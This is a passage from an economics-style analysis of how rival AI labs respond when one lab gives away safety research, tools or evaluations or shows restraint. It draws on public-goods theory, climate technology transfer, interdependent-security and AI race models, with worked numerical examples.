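The rival that pays 10 already has the necessary staff. It cuts its own work to the minimum of 1 unit, so its spending falls from 23 to 10, and its losses fall slightly, from 10 to 8. The rival that pays 60 was doing about half a unit. It increases its work to 1 unit to get access to the method, so its spending rises from 31 to 60 and its losses fall from 60 to 8. The laggard would have to spend 120 to avoid losses of 92, so it continues to do nothing.

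The middle rival spends more on its own work because outside knowledge has become available. Economists trace this idea to Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who published a model of it in 1989. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability comes largely from what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned Pascal.

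In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's research produces new knowledge and also increases the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use. Leaks of knowledge discourage research because competitors profit from the firm's findings, but they also encourage it because the firm has to do its own research to exploit what leaks from competitors. Cohen and Levinthal show that the second effect can be strong enough for leaks to increase research spending, whereas economists had usually assumed that leaks discourage research. An increase is most likely when the knowledge is hard to learn and when a competitor's technical progress does little damage to the firm's profits.

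Close competition among leading AI labs weakens the effect for research that makes models more capable. The effect may be stronger for safety research, if a lab loses fewer customers when a rival's model becomes safer than when it becomes more capable.

A firm's own research doesn't help it absorb outside knowledge that anyone can use without special expertise. A gift of such knowledge works like the ready-made filter. Cohen and Levinthal expect learning to be harder when knowledge is complex, not clearly written down, or not produced with the firm's needs in mind, and when the field moves quickly or builds heavily on earlier results. Much AI safety research fits that description. If a donor lab turns its research into polished software, more laggards can use it, but they also have less reason to hire people who understand the research.

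The 1989 model shows that free knowledge can raise a firm's research spending, not that it usually does. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), add that firms may still do less research than would be best for society. Cohen and Levinthal tested the model's predictions on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of laboratory managers. They had no direct measure of how easy the knowledge was to learn, so they inferred this from where the knowledge came from. For example, they treated university research as less tailored to a firm's needs than knowledge from equipment suppliers. Comparisons between industries can show whether research spending follows the predicted pattern, but not how one firm would respond to a particular gift from a competitor.

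Laggards are the least likely to respond by building expertise. Aghion and Jaravel point out that when a firm's absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase its incentive to build that capacity. The firm may not even notice the opportunity, because Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate the value of having more. Hiring one specialist to follow the research may not be enough, since the specialist's colleagues need enough background to understand what the specialist tells them.

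### What happens when countries share clean technology

The rivals discussed so far care only about their own accidents. Some AI labs also want the whole industry to be safe. The closest comparison for them is climate policy, where every country benefits from lower emissions no matter which country makes the cuts. Economists have studied what happens when one country gives others a cheaper way to cut emissions.

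In these models, a country can lose by acquiring a better technology, even if it gets it for free. *Technological Transfers in Global Climate Policy* (Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer, 2015) explains this paradox, which Wolfgang Buchholz and Kai Konrad described in 1994. In one of its examples, ten identical countries divide their resources between private use and emission cuts. Each country tries to maximize its own private use multiplied by the total emission cuts. The results below assume that each country has 100 units of resources and that a new technology produces 10 percent more emission cuts per unit spent.

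| Countries with the better technology | Total emission cuts | Each country with it spends | Each country without it spends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.9 | – | 9.1 |
| One | 91.8 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| Nine | 99.1 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| All ten | 100 | 9.1 | – |

A country that keeps the technology to itself nearly doubles its spending, but the others cut back and the total rises by only 1 percent. The country would be better off, by its own preferences, with the old technology. A country can even gain by choosing the costlier technology, because this commits it to doing little and leads the others to do more.

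If all ten countries have the technology, the total rises by 10 percent and nobody cuts spending, so the offset rate is zero. If an outsider instead donated 9.1 units of finished emission cuts, which would also bring the total to 100 if nobody reacted, the countries would reduce their own contributions by 8.3 units and the total would rise by only 0.8. Under these preferences, countries spend the same amount when everyone's costs fall by the same proportion. Other preferences would give a different number, but the reason for the contrast is general. Donated emission cuts make each country's next unit of spending less valuable to it, while better technology makes that unit buy a larger reduction in emissions.

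Buchholz and colleagues prove their general results for small improvements among countries that start out equal. Sharing increases total emission cuts only if developing the technology doesn't cost too much, because the research uses resources the donor could have spent on cutting emissions. In the ten-country example, a lone inventor gains from a small, costless improvement only if at least five other countries can make full use of it. Giving the technology away is then in the inventor's own interest.

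Recipients may refuse the better technology, however. If nine countries already have it, the tenth can keep the old one, spend 0.9 and get the benefit of 99.1 units of emission cuts. If it accepts, it spends 9.1 and total cuts rise only to 100, so it does better by refusing.

Stranlund's *On the Strategic Potential of Technological Aid in International Environmental Relations* (1996) reaches a more favourable result for two countries. An advanced country gives its technology to a less advanced rival without conditions, and each then decides for itself how much pollution to prevent. Stranlund finds that in a number of plausible circumstances the transfer leaves at least one country better off and neither worse off. So an unconditional gift can work between rivals that don't cooperate.

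A shared technology can also change when rivals act. *Technology Transfers for Climate Change* (Elsayyad and Morath, 2013) models two countries that don't yet know how much they will value climate protection. Each can contribute now, or wait until it knows more and pay more. Each is also tempted to wait because the other may contribute first. Elsayyad and Morath identify conditions under which sharing a cheaper technology leads the other country to contribute now, which reduces the burden on the country that shared it. AI labs face a similar choice about dangers that may appear in future models. A free tool that made those dangers cheaper to study today might persuade a rival to begin before the evidence was conclusive. But a rival that expected a much better tool next year might wait for it.

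The incentive to refuse probably matters less among AI labs than among countries. It exists only if the rival wants others to take over its share of a common task. A company protecting its own products gains directly from cheaper safety. In the example with a price of 10, the auditing tool cuts the combined cost of safety work and accidents from 33 to 20. Refusal also has to be hard to reverse before others will respond to it. A lab that turns down free software can download it the next day, while a country that has just built coal plants can't replace them quickly.

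## How the answer depends on whether safety is set by the total, the best or the worst effort

Most of the models so far add up everyone's safety work, so a unit from the donor lab can replace a unit from a rival. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this *sum* rule with two others. Under the *best-shot* rule, the shared level of protection equals the largest single effort, and under the *weakest-link* rule it equals the smallest.

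*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) illustrates the three rules with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, the city's safety depends on the sum of its citizens' efforts. If champions settle disputes in single combat, it depends on the best knight. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest family.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) works out what each party does when it weighs only its own benefits and costs. As an example, suppose two of the labs from the previous section, a low-cost lab that pays 10 per unit of safety and a high-cost lab that pays 60, now share a risk. Each expects to lose 100·exp(−F), where F is the shared level of protection. Acting alone, the low-cost lab would want 2.30 units and the high-cost lab 0.51.

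Under both the sum and best-shot rules, the low-cost lab supplies all 2.30 units and the high-cost lab supplies nothing. In general, as Varian shows, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost supplies all the effort. Under the weakest-link rule, neither lab gains by doing more than the other, so each matches the lower effort. They can settle anywhere between zero and 0.51 units, the most the high-cost lab would want. Even at 0.51, each lab expects to lose 60, compared with 10 under the other two rules.

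Hirshleifer nevertheless found that under-provision, the gap between what people contribute and what would be best for them jointly, shrinks under the weakest-link rule and grows under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, each unit requires everyone to contribute, so nobody can leave the work to someone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the prediction in experiments where people contributed in turn. Participants free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

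### Matching the rules to dangers from AI

The sum rule seems to fit the search for flaws in software that many AI labs use, since a fix found by anyone protects everyone. Anderson and Moore suggest that testing for vulnerabilities may work this way, although writing the software can follow the weakest-link rule, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw. Whether the sum rule fits even testing is disputed. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all, and argues that if a program has very many flaws, removing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another. Andy Ozment's study of the operating system FreeBSD, which Anderson and Moore describe, found that people are likely to rediscover the same flaws. That makes each fix more valuable, but it also means that two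 teams' findings overlap. For example, two teams that each independently find half the flaws would together find three-quarters of them.

A decisive discovery in alignment would fit the best-shot rule. Blomquist and colleagues' possible example is a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. But there may be no single discovery of this kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) doubts that any one technique can be dependable enough to prevent catastrophes, and recommends several layers of protection. If two techniques each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000, so the second-best technique is well worth having. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety research as accumulating knowledge that lowers the monthly chance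 of catastrophe, which is closer to the sum rule. It also notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of research lowers that chance.

The weakest-link rule naturally fits a catastrophe that any one careless lab could cause. Blomquist and colleagues compare this danger to infectious disease, which can start in one place and cross borders. Taken strictly, though, the rule implies that only the most careless lab matters. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead gives each developer an independent chance of causing a disaster. If the donor lab's chance is 5 percent and the laggard's is 20 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is 24 percent. Cutting the donor's chance by four points lowers this to 20.8 percent, while cutting the laggard's by four points lowers it to 20.2 percent. Each point cut from the donor's risk therefore helps almost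 as much as a point cut from the laggard's. The laggard's risk may still be easier to reduce if it has not yet taken the easy precautions.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, so a competitor with little chance of winning adds little risk. Economists study cases between the sum and weakest-link rules, which Cornes (2007) calls "weaker link" in *Weak Links, Good Shots*.

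### When rivals drop duplicate work

Under the best-shot rule, a rival can drop its own work without making anyone less safe. Suppose the donor lab publishes a finished method worth 3 units. The low-cost lab drops its own method, worth 2.30, and saves the 23 it was spending on it. Nobody would have used the weaker method anyway, so the offset rate is zero.

A slightly worse donated method can do harm if it is good enough to use but worse than the work it replaces. If it is worth 2 units, the low-cost lab can use it for free and expect to lose 13.5. Developing its own method would reduce those losses to 10, but would cost 23. The lab therefore takes the free method, and expected losses rise from 10 to 13.5. If the donated method were worth only 1 unit, the lab would ignore it and keep developing its own. The problem disappears if the lab can build on the donated method, as it often can with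 published research, because the efforts then add up.

Duplicate attempts also provide insurance when research might fail. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a model in which each party chooses the chance that its own protective measure will work, and one success is enough to protect everyone. Each increase in that chance costs more than the last. Suppose a rival acting alone would choose a 50 percent chance. If a donor supplies an independent measure with a 40 percent chance, the rival cuts its own to 30 percent. The chance of protection rises from 50 to 58 percent, but it would have reached 70 percent if the rival had stayed at 50. The rival's cut therefore cancels 12 of the 20 percentage points the donor would have added, an offset rate of 0.6.

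If both labs were instead testing the same idea, and would succeed or fail together, dropping the second attempt would do no harm. The harm from dropping work therefore depends on how much it differed from the donor's. A rival that stops repeating the donor's experiments does less harm than one that closes the only team pursuing another approach.

### Lifting the laggard

Under the strict weakest-link rule, the donor lab's own extra care doesn't improve overall safety unless it also leads the least careful lab to do more. If two labs are tied for least careful, improving only one of them doesn't help either.

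A gift that lowers the high-cost lab's safety costs raises the amount of safety that lab wants, and other labs then have a reason to match it. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one party's costs benefits everyone, including when the parties don't know one another's costs. Giving away finished work is a less reliable way to raise the shared level of safety. A ready-made filter given to every lab would raise that level only if the filter were worth more than the 0.51 units that the high-cost lab wants. A filter worth less would just replace some of that lab's own work.

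The weakest-link rule also removes the advantage of committing to do little. Under the sum rule, a lab that commits first to doing no safety work can leave that work to the other labs, but under the weakest-link rule they would respond by doing nothing too. Varian shows that when parties act in turn under the weakest-link rule, they reach the highest level of effort that the least willing party would accept.

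Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested gifts under this rule with 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair had a richer and a poorer player, and the smaller of the two total contributions set the shared level. Depending on the version of the game, the richer player could help by giving the poorer player money or by contributing directly on the poorer player's side. In theory, both kinds of help should have worked equally well. Direct contributions produced a higher shared level when the players had 8.25 and 1.75 units, but money did better when they had 6.25 and 3.75. In both cases, the pairs generally fell short of the predicted level.

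Donated safety tools resemble the direct contributions, so the result is encouraging for gifts to much poorer developers. It is less informative about a lagging developer that has plenty of money but little interest in safety.

### Why one firm's care can depend on another's

Firms can also respond to one another's safety efforts when none of them gives its work away. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled airlines deciding whether to screen the bags their passengers check in. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

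Two AI labs could face the same problem. Suppose a lab without protection has a 0.2 chance of causing a disaster that hits itself and a 0.1 chance of causing one that hits the other lab. A lab hit by either kind of disaster loses 1,000, and a second disaster adds no further loss. Protection prevents all disasters that start at the lab that has it, but none that start elsewhere.

If the other lab is careful, an unprotected lab expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000, or 200, and a protected one expects to lose nothing, so protection is worth 200. If the other lab is careless, an unprotected lab expects to lose 200 from its own failures and 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 80, from the other lab's, for a total of 280. A protected lab still expects to lose 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, from the other lab's failures, so protection is worth only 180.

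The missing 20 is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000. It comes from the cases in which both kinds of failure would have happened, so the lab would have suffered the loss even if it had prevented its own failure. More generally, if p is the chance that a lab causes its own failure, q the chance of a spillover and L the loss, protection is worth pL when the other lab is careful and pL(1 − q) when it is careless.

If protection costs 190, each lab's total expected cost is as follows.

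| | Other lab protects itself | Other lab does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lab protects itself | 190 | 290 |
| Lab does not | 200 | 280 |

Each lab does best by copying the other. Both can end up careless, at a cost of 280 each, although they would be better off if both protected themselves, at a cost of 190 each. If one lab can persuade the other that it will protect itself, the other has a selfish reason to do the same. If protection cost less than 180, each lab would protect itself whatever the other did, and if it cost more than 200, neither would.

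### How care spreads

When firms influence one another in this way, a change at one firm can lead others to change. Kunreuther and Heal use the economist Thomas Schelling's term *tipping* for the point at which enough firms protect themselves that the rest follow. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for tipping among firms that differ.

A version of the model for computer networks, in which one infected machine can infect all the others, shows how tipping could work among AI labs. With the same probabilities, protection is worth 200 to a lab if every other lab is careful, 180 if one is careless, 162 if two are and about 146 if three are. Suppose protection would cost four labs 150, 160, 175 and 190 respectively. If all four are careless, none has a reason to change, because protection is worth only about 146 to each.

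Now suppose a donor releases a tool that cuts one lab's cost of protection from 150 to 140 but is of no use to the others. That lab protects itself, which raises the value of protection to 162 for each of the others. The lab with a cost of 160 then protects itself, followed by the labs with costs of 175 and 190, so a saving of 10 at one lab leads all four to protect themselves. If the donor then withdrew the tool, the first lab would continue, because protection would be worth 200 to it and cost 150.

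The process is harder to start when there are more labs. With ten labs, protection is worth only about 77 to one lab if the other nine are careless. In the airline version, where a dangerous bag can reach only one other airline, protection would still be worth about 181.

The effect is also weak unless a careless rival is quite likely to ruin other labs. If the spillover probability were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, protection would be worth 198 next to one careless lab and 200 next to a careful one. A rival's behaviour would then change a company's decision only if the company were already almost indifferent. Everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, may hardly affect other labs. Tipping is therefore more plausible for catastrophes that would harm the whole industry, and then only if the industry's leaders believe the danger is substantial.

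Kunreuther and Heal point out that vaccination works in the opposite way. A vaccine protects people from infections they could catch from others, so they have less reason to get one when everyone around them is vaccinated. A lab's tests of its own models resemble baggage screening, because they don't protect it from another lab's failures. Its defenses against attacks by other labs' models are more like a vaccine. A gift that made other labs' models safer could lead the lab to spend less on those defenses while giving it more reason to test its own models.

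### One tool, two responses

The same gift can produce opposite responses. Suppose the donor releases an auditing tool that halves the price of safety for the two labs that pay 10 and 60 per unit.

If the labs use it to look for flaws in shared software, and safety depends on their total effort, the low-cost lab cuts its spending from 23 to 15, as it did when protecting only itself. The offset rate is again 0.44, and the high-cost lab still does nothing.

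If the danger is a catastrophe that follows the weakest-link rule, and the labs start at the highest safety level both will accept, the high-cost lab now wants 1.20 units of safety instead of 0.51, and the low-cost lab has a reason to match it. Both spend more, and each lab's expected losses fall from 60 to 30. If spending had not changed, losses would have fallen only to 36, so the offset rate is −0.25.

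A company could use the same tool to search for flaws in shared software and to test its own models. It might then put less effort into the search while testing its models more thoroughly, so a donor lab that wants to know how rivals responded to the tool would have to look at the two kinds of work separately.

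## How rivals react to a safer competitor in models and experiments of an AI race

In the models described so far, a lab could spend more on safety without losing its place to a competitor. In a race, safety takes time or resources that would otherwise make the lab faster, so becoming safer may make it easier to beat.

A safety-minded lab can practise *restraint*, by slowing down or by moving resources from speed to its own safety, or it can give others safety research, tools or evaluations. Restraint makes the lab a weaker opponent and its own systems less dangerous. A gift lets rivals be safer at the same speed, or faster at the same level of safety, and the donor may not have slowed down. A rival could therefore relax in response to restraint but speed up in response to a gift. Most formal work on AI races is about restraint, so its results may not apply to gifts.

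### The early model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each lab has a level of capability, and safety precautions slow the lab down. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys everything of value. The model also includes *enmity*, or how much a lab minds a rival winning.

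Suppose each lab values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A lab's speed is its capability minus its safety, and safety runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk of disaster). If the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety s, the second lab can win only with safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth less than s − Δ to the second lab, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the leader can stay ahead with safety of up to Δ/e. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

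In this model the labs' precautions are complements. If the leader is more careful, the second lab can also be more careful and still win, while a lab that cuts its precautions pressures the others to do the same.

The model covers restraint but does not include gifts of safety research or tools. Suppose a gift halved the speed a lab must give up for each unit of safety. With enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 would then reach 0.6 units of safety instead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 percent. The leader would still give up the same amount of speed for safety, so the offset rate would be zero.

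### Committing to go slower

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also study restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off.

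A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two labs each have 100 units of resources. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on speed. If it wins, the percentage chance of disaster equals the number of units it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, while a loss or a disaster is worth nothing. Each lab then does best by spending 33 units on speed, which makes the chance of disaster 33 percent.

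If one lab commits to spending only 28 units on speed, the other cuts its own speed spending to 32, because it can give up a little speed and still have a better than even chance of winning. The chance of disaster falls to 30 percent. The committed lab's expected payoff rises from 33.3 to 33.7, and its rival's rises to 36.3. If the committed lab instead spent only 10 units on speed, the rival would spend 23 and the chance of disaster would fall further, to 19 percent, but the committed lab's payoff would drop to 27.

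In this example, a donated safety tool has a very different effect from restraint. If the tool halved the chance of disaster at every level of speed spending, each lab would double its speed spending to 67 and the chance of disaster would still be 33 percent, an offset rate of 1. The offset is complete only because the formulas are so simple, but the labs' reasons would apply more widely. A lab has less need for speed when a rival shows restraint, whereas a tool of this kind encourages it to speed up by making speed less dangerous.

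Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris, this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at the same critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. A free safety tool resembles extra resources for any lab that would otherwise have paid for it. By this reasoning, the same tool could lower risk in an industry with few labs and raise it in one with many.

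### One restrained lab and two rivals

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a model to estimate how far rivals follow a safer competitor. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, while the share for safety is fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize.

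Gan sets up the model so that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The table shows what happens if one lab restrains itself and if a rule holds all three labs to the same research share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab restrains itself | Chance under a common rule |
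|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The 0.06 percent in the last row is the share that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. One lab that adopts it alone achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. Part of that reduction comes from its rivals, which slow down in response. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent, instead of to 57.

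The rivals change their speed because their odds of winning the prize improve, not because the restrained lab has made the world safer. Less danger from that lab raises a rival's expected payoff by the same proportion at every speed, so it doesn't make any particular speed more attractive. With one lab nearly out of the race, the odds for each of the other two rise from a third to about a half. Each rival now has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But each also has a reason to speed up, because another month's lead improves its odds by more in a contest between two labs than in one between three.

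Whether rivals slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with the value a lab keeps even if it loses. In the table, the prize is three times that retained value. When a rival's chance of winning rises from a third to a half, its proportional gain from an extra month's lead falls by 10 percent, so it slows down. If the prize were half the retained value, the gain would rise by 5 percent and the rival would speed up. For small acts of restraint among N identical labs, Gan shows that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the retained value, which is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five. A lab that slows a little is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more labs.

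### More productive safety research

Labs in this model don't give anything away, but Gan also varies how much knowledge a month of safety research produces at every lab. Giving away good research methods might have an effect similar to raising that amount. The labs' response reduces the benefit if the research is already fairly productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Research share labs choose | Chance of catastrophe at a 50% share | Chance at the share labs choose |
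|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three-quarters of baseline | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| Twice baseline | 95% | 32% | 44% |

Compared with the baseline, the three improvements have offset rates of about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.29. Labs go faster because delay has become less useful. A month's delay gives safety research time to reduce future dangers, but it reduces them by less if research has already removed most of them.

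The response reverses if safety research starts out less productive. At three-quarters of the baseline productivity, labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows, and the other 5 percent into safety. Raising productivity to the baseline cuts the capability share to 50 percent, because each month of safety research now removes enough danger to justify the delay. The chance of catastrophe falls from 89 to 75 percent; had labs kept the capability share at 95 percent, it would have fallen only to 81 percent. Free safety research can therefore make labs more cautious if safety research is unproductive to begin with, even though it can speed them up when safety research is already productive.

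These figures measure only changes in speed. The model fixes the share of compute that labs spend on safety, so it can't be used to predict whether they would cut their own safety research after a gift.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately, which labs have strong commercial reasons not to do. No lab could get ahead of the others, so all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Publishing safety findings doesn't have this effect, because the prize for arriving first remains. The slowdown also depends on every lab publishing all its capability findings immediately. A delay of a few months would restore part of the advantage of being first, and the model leaves out foreign rivals that could use the published findings.

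### Learning from a rival's release

A lab can also learn about safety from a rival that isn't trying to help it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. A firm that waits can test its own system privately, though the test may miss a danger. It can also watch what happens to its rival, which serves as a free safety test if their systems are similar.

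In this example, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe system and pays 400 in damages for an unsafe one. Firms that release together split the gains and losses equally. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps 60 percent of the market when the other joins later. Private tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems. The paper's formulas then give these expected payoffs.

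| | Other firm releases now | Other firm waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm releases now | 25 | 20 |
| Firm waits | 30 | 16 |

In Choi and colleagues' model, when one firm releases its system, the other does best to wait and learn from the result. The waiting firm free-rides on its rival's risk-taking rather than the rival's safety work, and this makes it more cautious. Choi and colleagues count the waiting as a loss when the two firms would have made more money if both had released early.

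Now suppose a donor gives both firms a test that catches 95 percent of unsafe systems. If both wait and use it, each expects a payoff of 33, which is more than the 20 it could get by going first. Both therefore test before releasing, and the chance that an unsafe system reaches the public falls from 25 to 2.4 percent. This is crowding in, because the free test has led both firms to do more testing of their own.

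Donating the better test doesn't help if being first is valuable enough. If the first firm would keep 80 percent of the market, each firm does best to release immediately whatever the other does, so neither uses the test. Each then has an expected payoff of 25, compared with 33 if both had waited. If the first firm would keep 70 percent, each firm does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to release immediately if it expects the other to do so. The paper attributes this kind of race to the fear of missing out. A donor could make it avoidable by providing the better test, but the firms would still need some assurance about each other's plans.

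The example assumes that a firm has to delay its release to use the test. A faster tool that fitted into the firm's existing schedule could be useful even in a race. The model also gives a reason for concern about free safety methods that every lab adopts, because these could make the risks of the labs' systems more similar. In the model, a race is more likely when the risks are similar. The systems are then more likely to both be safe, so the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, where the first to arrive has an advantage.

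### Safety progress from outside the race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the model that most clearly shows the effect of a lasting programme of free safety work. Two firms each choose how fast to develop their AI, at a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

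A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, disaster arrives at a constant rate λ above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to match the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If this difference exceeds λ, the firms can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.

A firm whose rival will race regardless would lose (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to the speed of the threshold, so it keeps racing unless λ is higher than (1 − g)α. When λ is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

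Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With α at 2, β at 1 and λ at 0.6, the firms race if g is 0.3, pace themselves if g is 0.8, and may do either if g is 0.5. Staying safe means giving up 70 percent of their top speed when g is 0.3, but only 20 percent when g is 0.8.

In this version, fast enough safety progress rules out racing because firms face the full danger as soon as they cross the threshold. Racing is more persistent if the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed. When the two speeds are close, a racing firm pulls ahead of the threshold so gradually that the danger takes a long time to build up.

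These cutoffs depend on how fast safety advances, not on its current level. One large release of safety research would raise the threshold once without changing how fast it rises, so it would not change whether two equally advanced firms at or below the threshold could sustain pacing. If the firms were far above the threshold, the release could turn a race into a pause by narrowing the gap. In the equilibrium with pacing, equally advanced firms race when they are far above the threshold and pause when they are only a little above it.

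Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until deployment, because one firm can build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators within the firms could help by revealing progress sooner. Free evaluations might do the same, but only if labs let outsiders run them on unreleased models.

The firms in this model do no safety research themselves, so they have none to cut. If real labs responded to a donor's programme by cutting their own contributions to shared research, the programme would bring the threshold forward by less than the donor intended.

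### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned it more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, which were split if there was a tie.

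A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. Even when the maximum was 90 percent, players had a strong incentive to take some risk. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would earn 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize but face a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

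The researchers recorded two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitudes to risk, which they measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round of each race. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This was the most consistent pattern in their main analysis, but it may partly reflect that some pairs play less safely than others throughout. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical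 significance. They also caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race.

The paper's evidence about falling behind is weaker than its title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates are reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

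Choosing Safe in this game is a form of restraint, so the experiment offers some support for the idea that both restraint and risk-taking spread between competitors. It does not test how people respond to gifts, because players could not give each other anything. It also leaves out shared danger, since a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk. To study gifts, researchers could let one player pay to lower another's chance of a setback, then see whether the recipient chose Unsafe more often.

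### What makes safety efforts substitutes or complements

When labs want speed mainly to beat one another, restraint by one usually encourages restraint by the others, so their safety efforts are complements. This can fail when there are many labs or the prize is small, because an extra month's lead may be more tempting against weaker rivals. If labs cared mainly about the industry's total safety, like contributors in the standard model of shared goods, their efforts would be substitutes, and each would do less as the others did more. A real lab could have both motives, and the balance between them might change as it came closer to winning.

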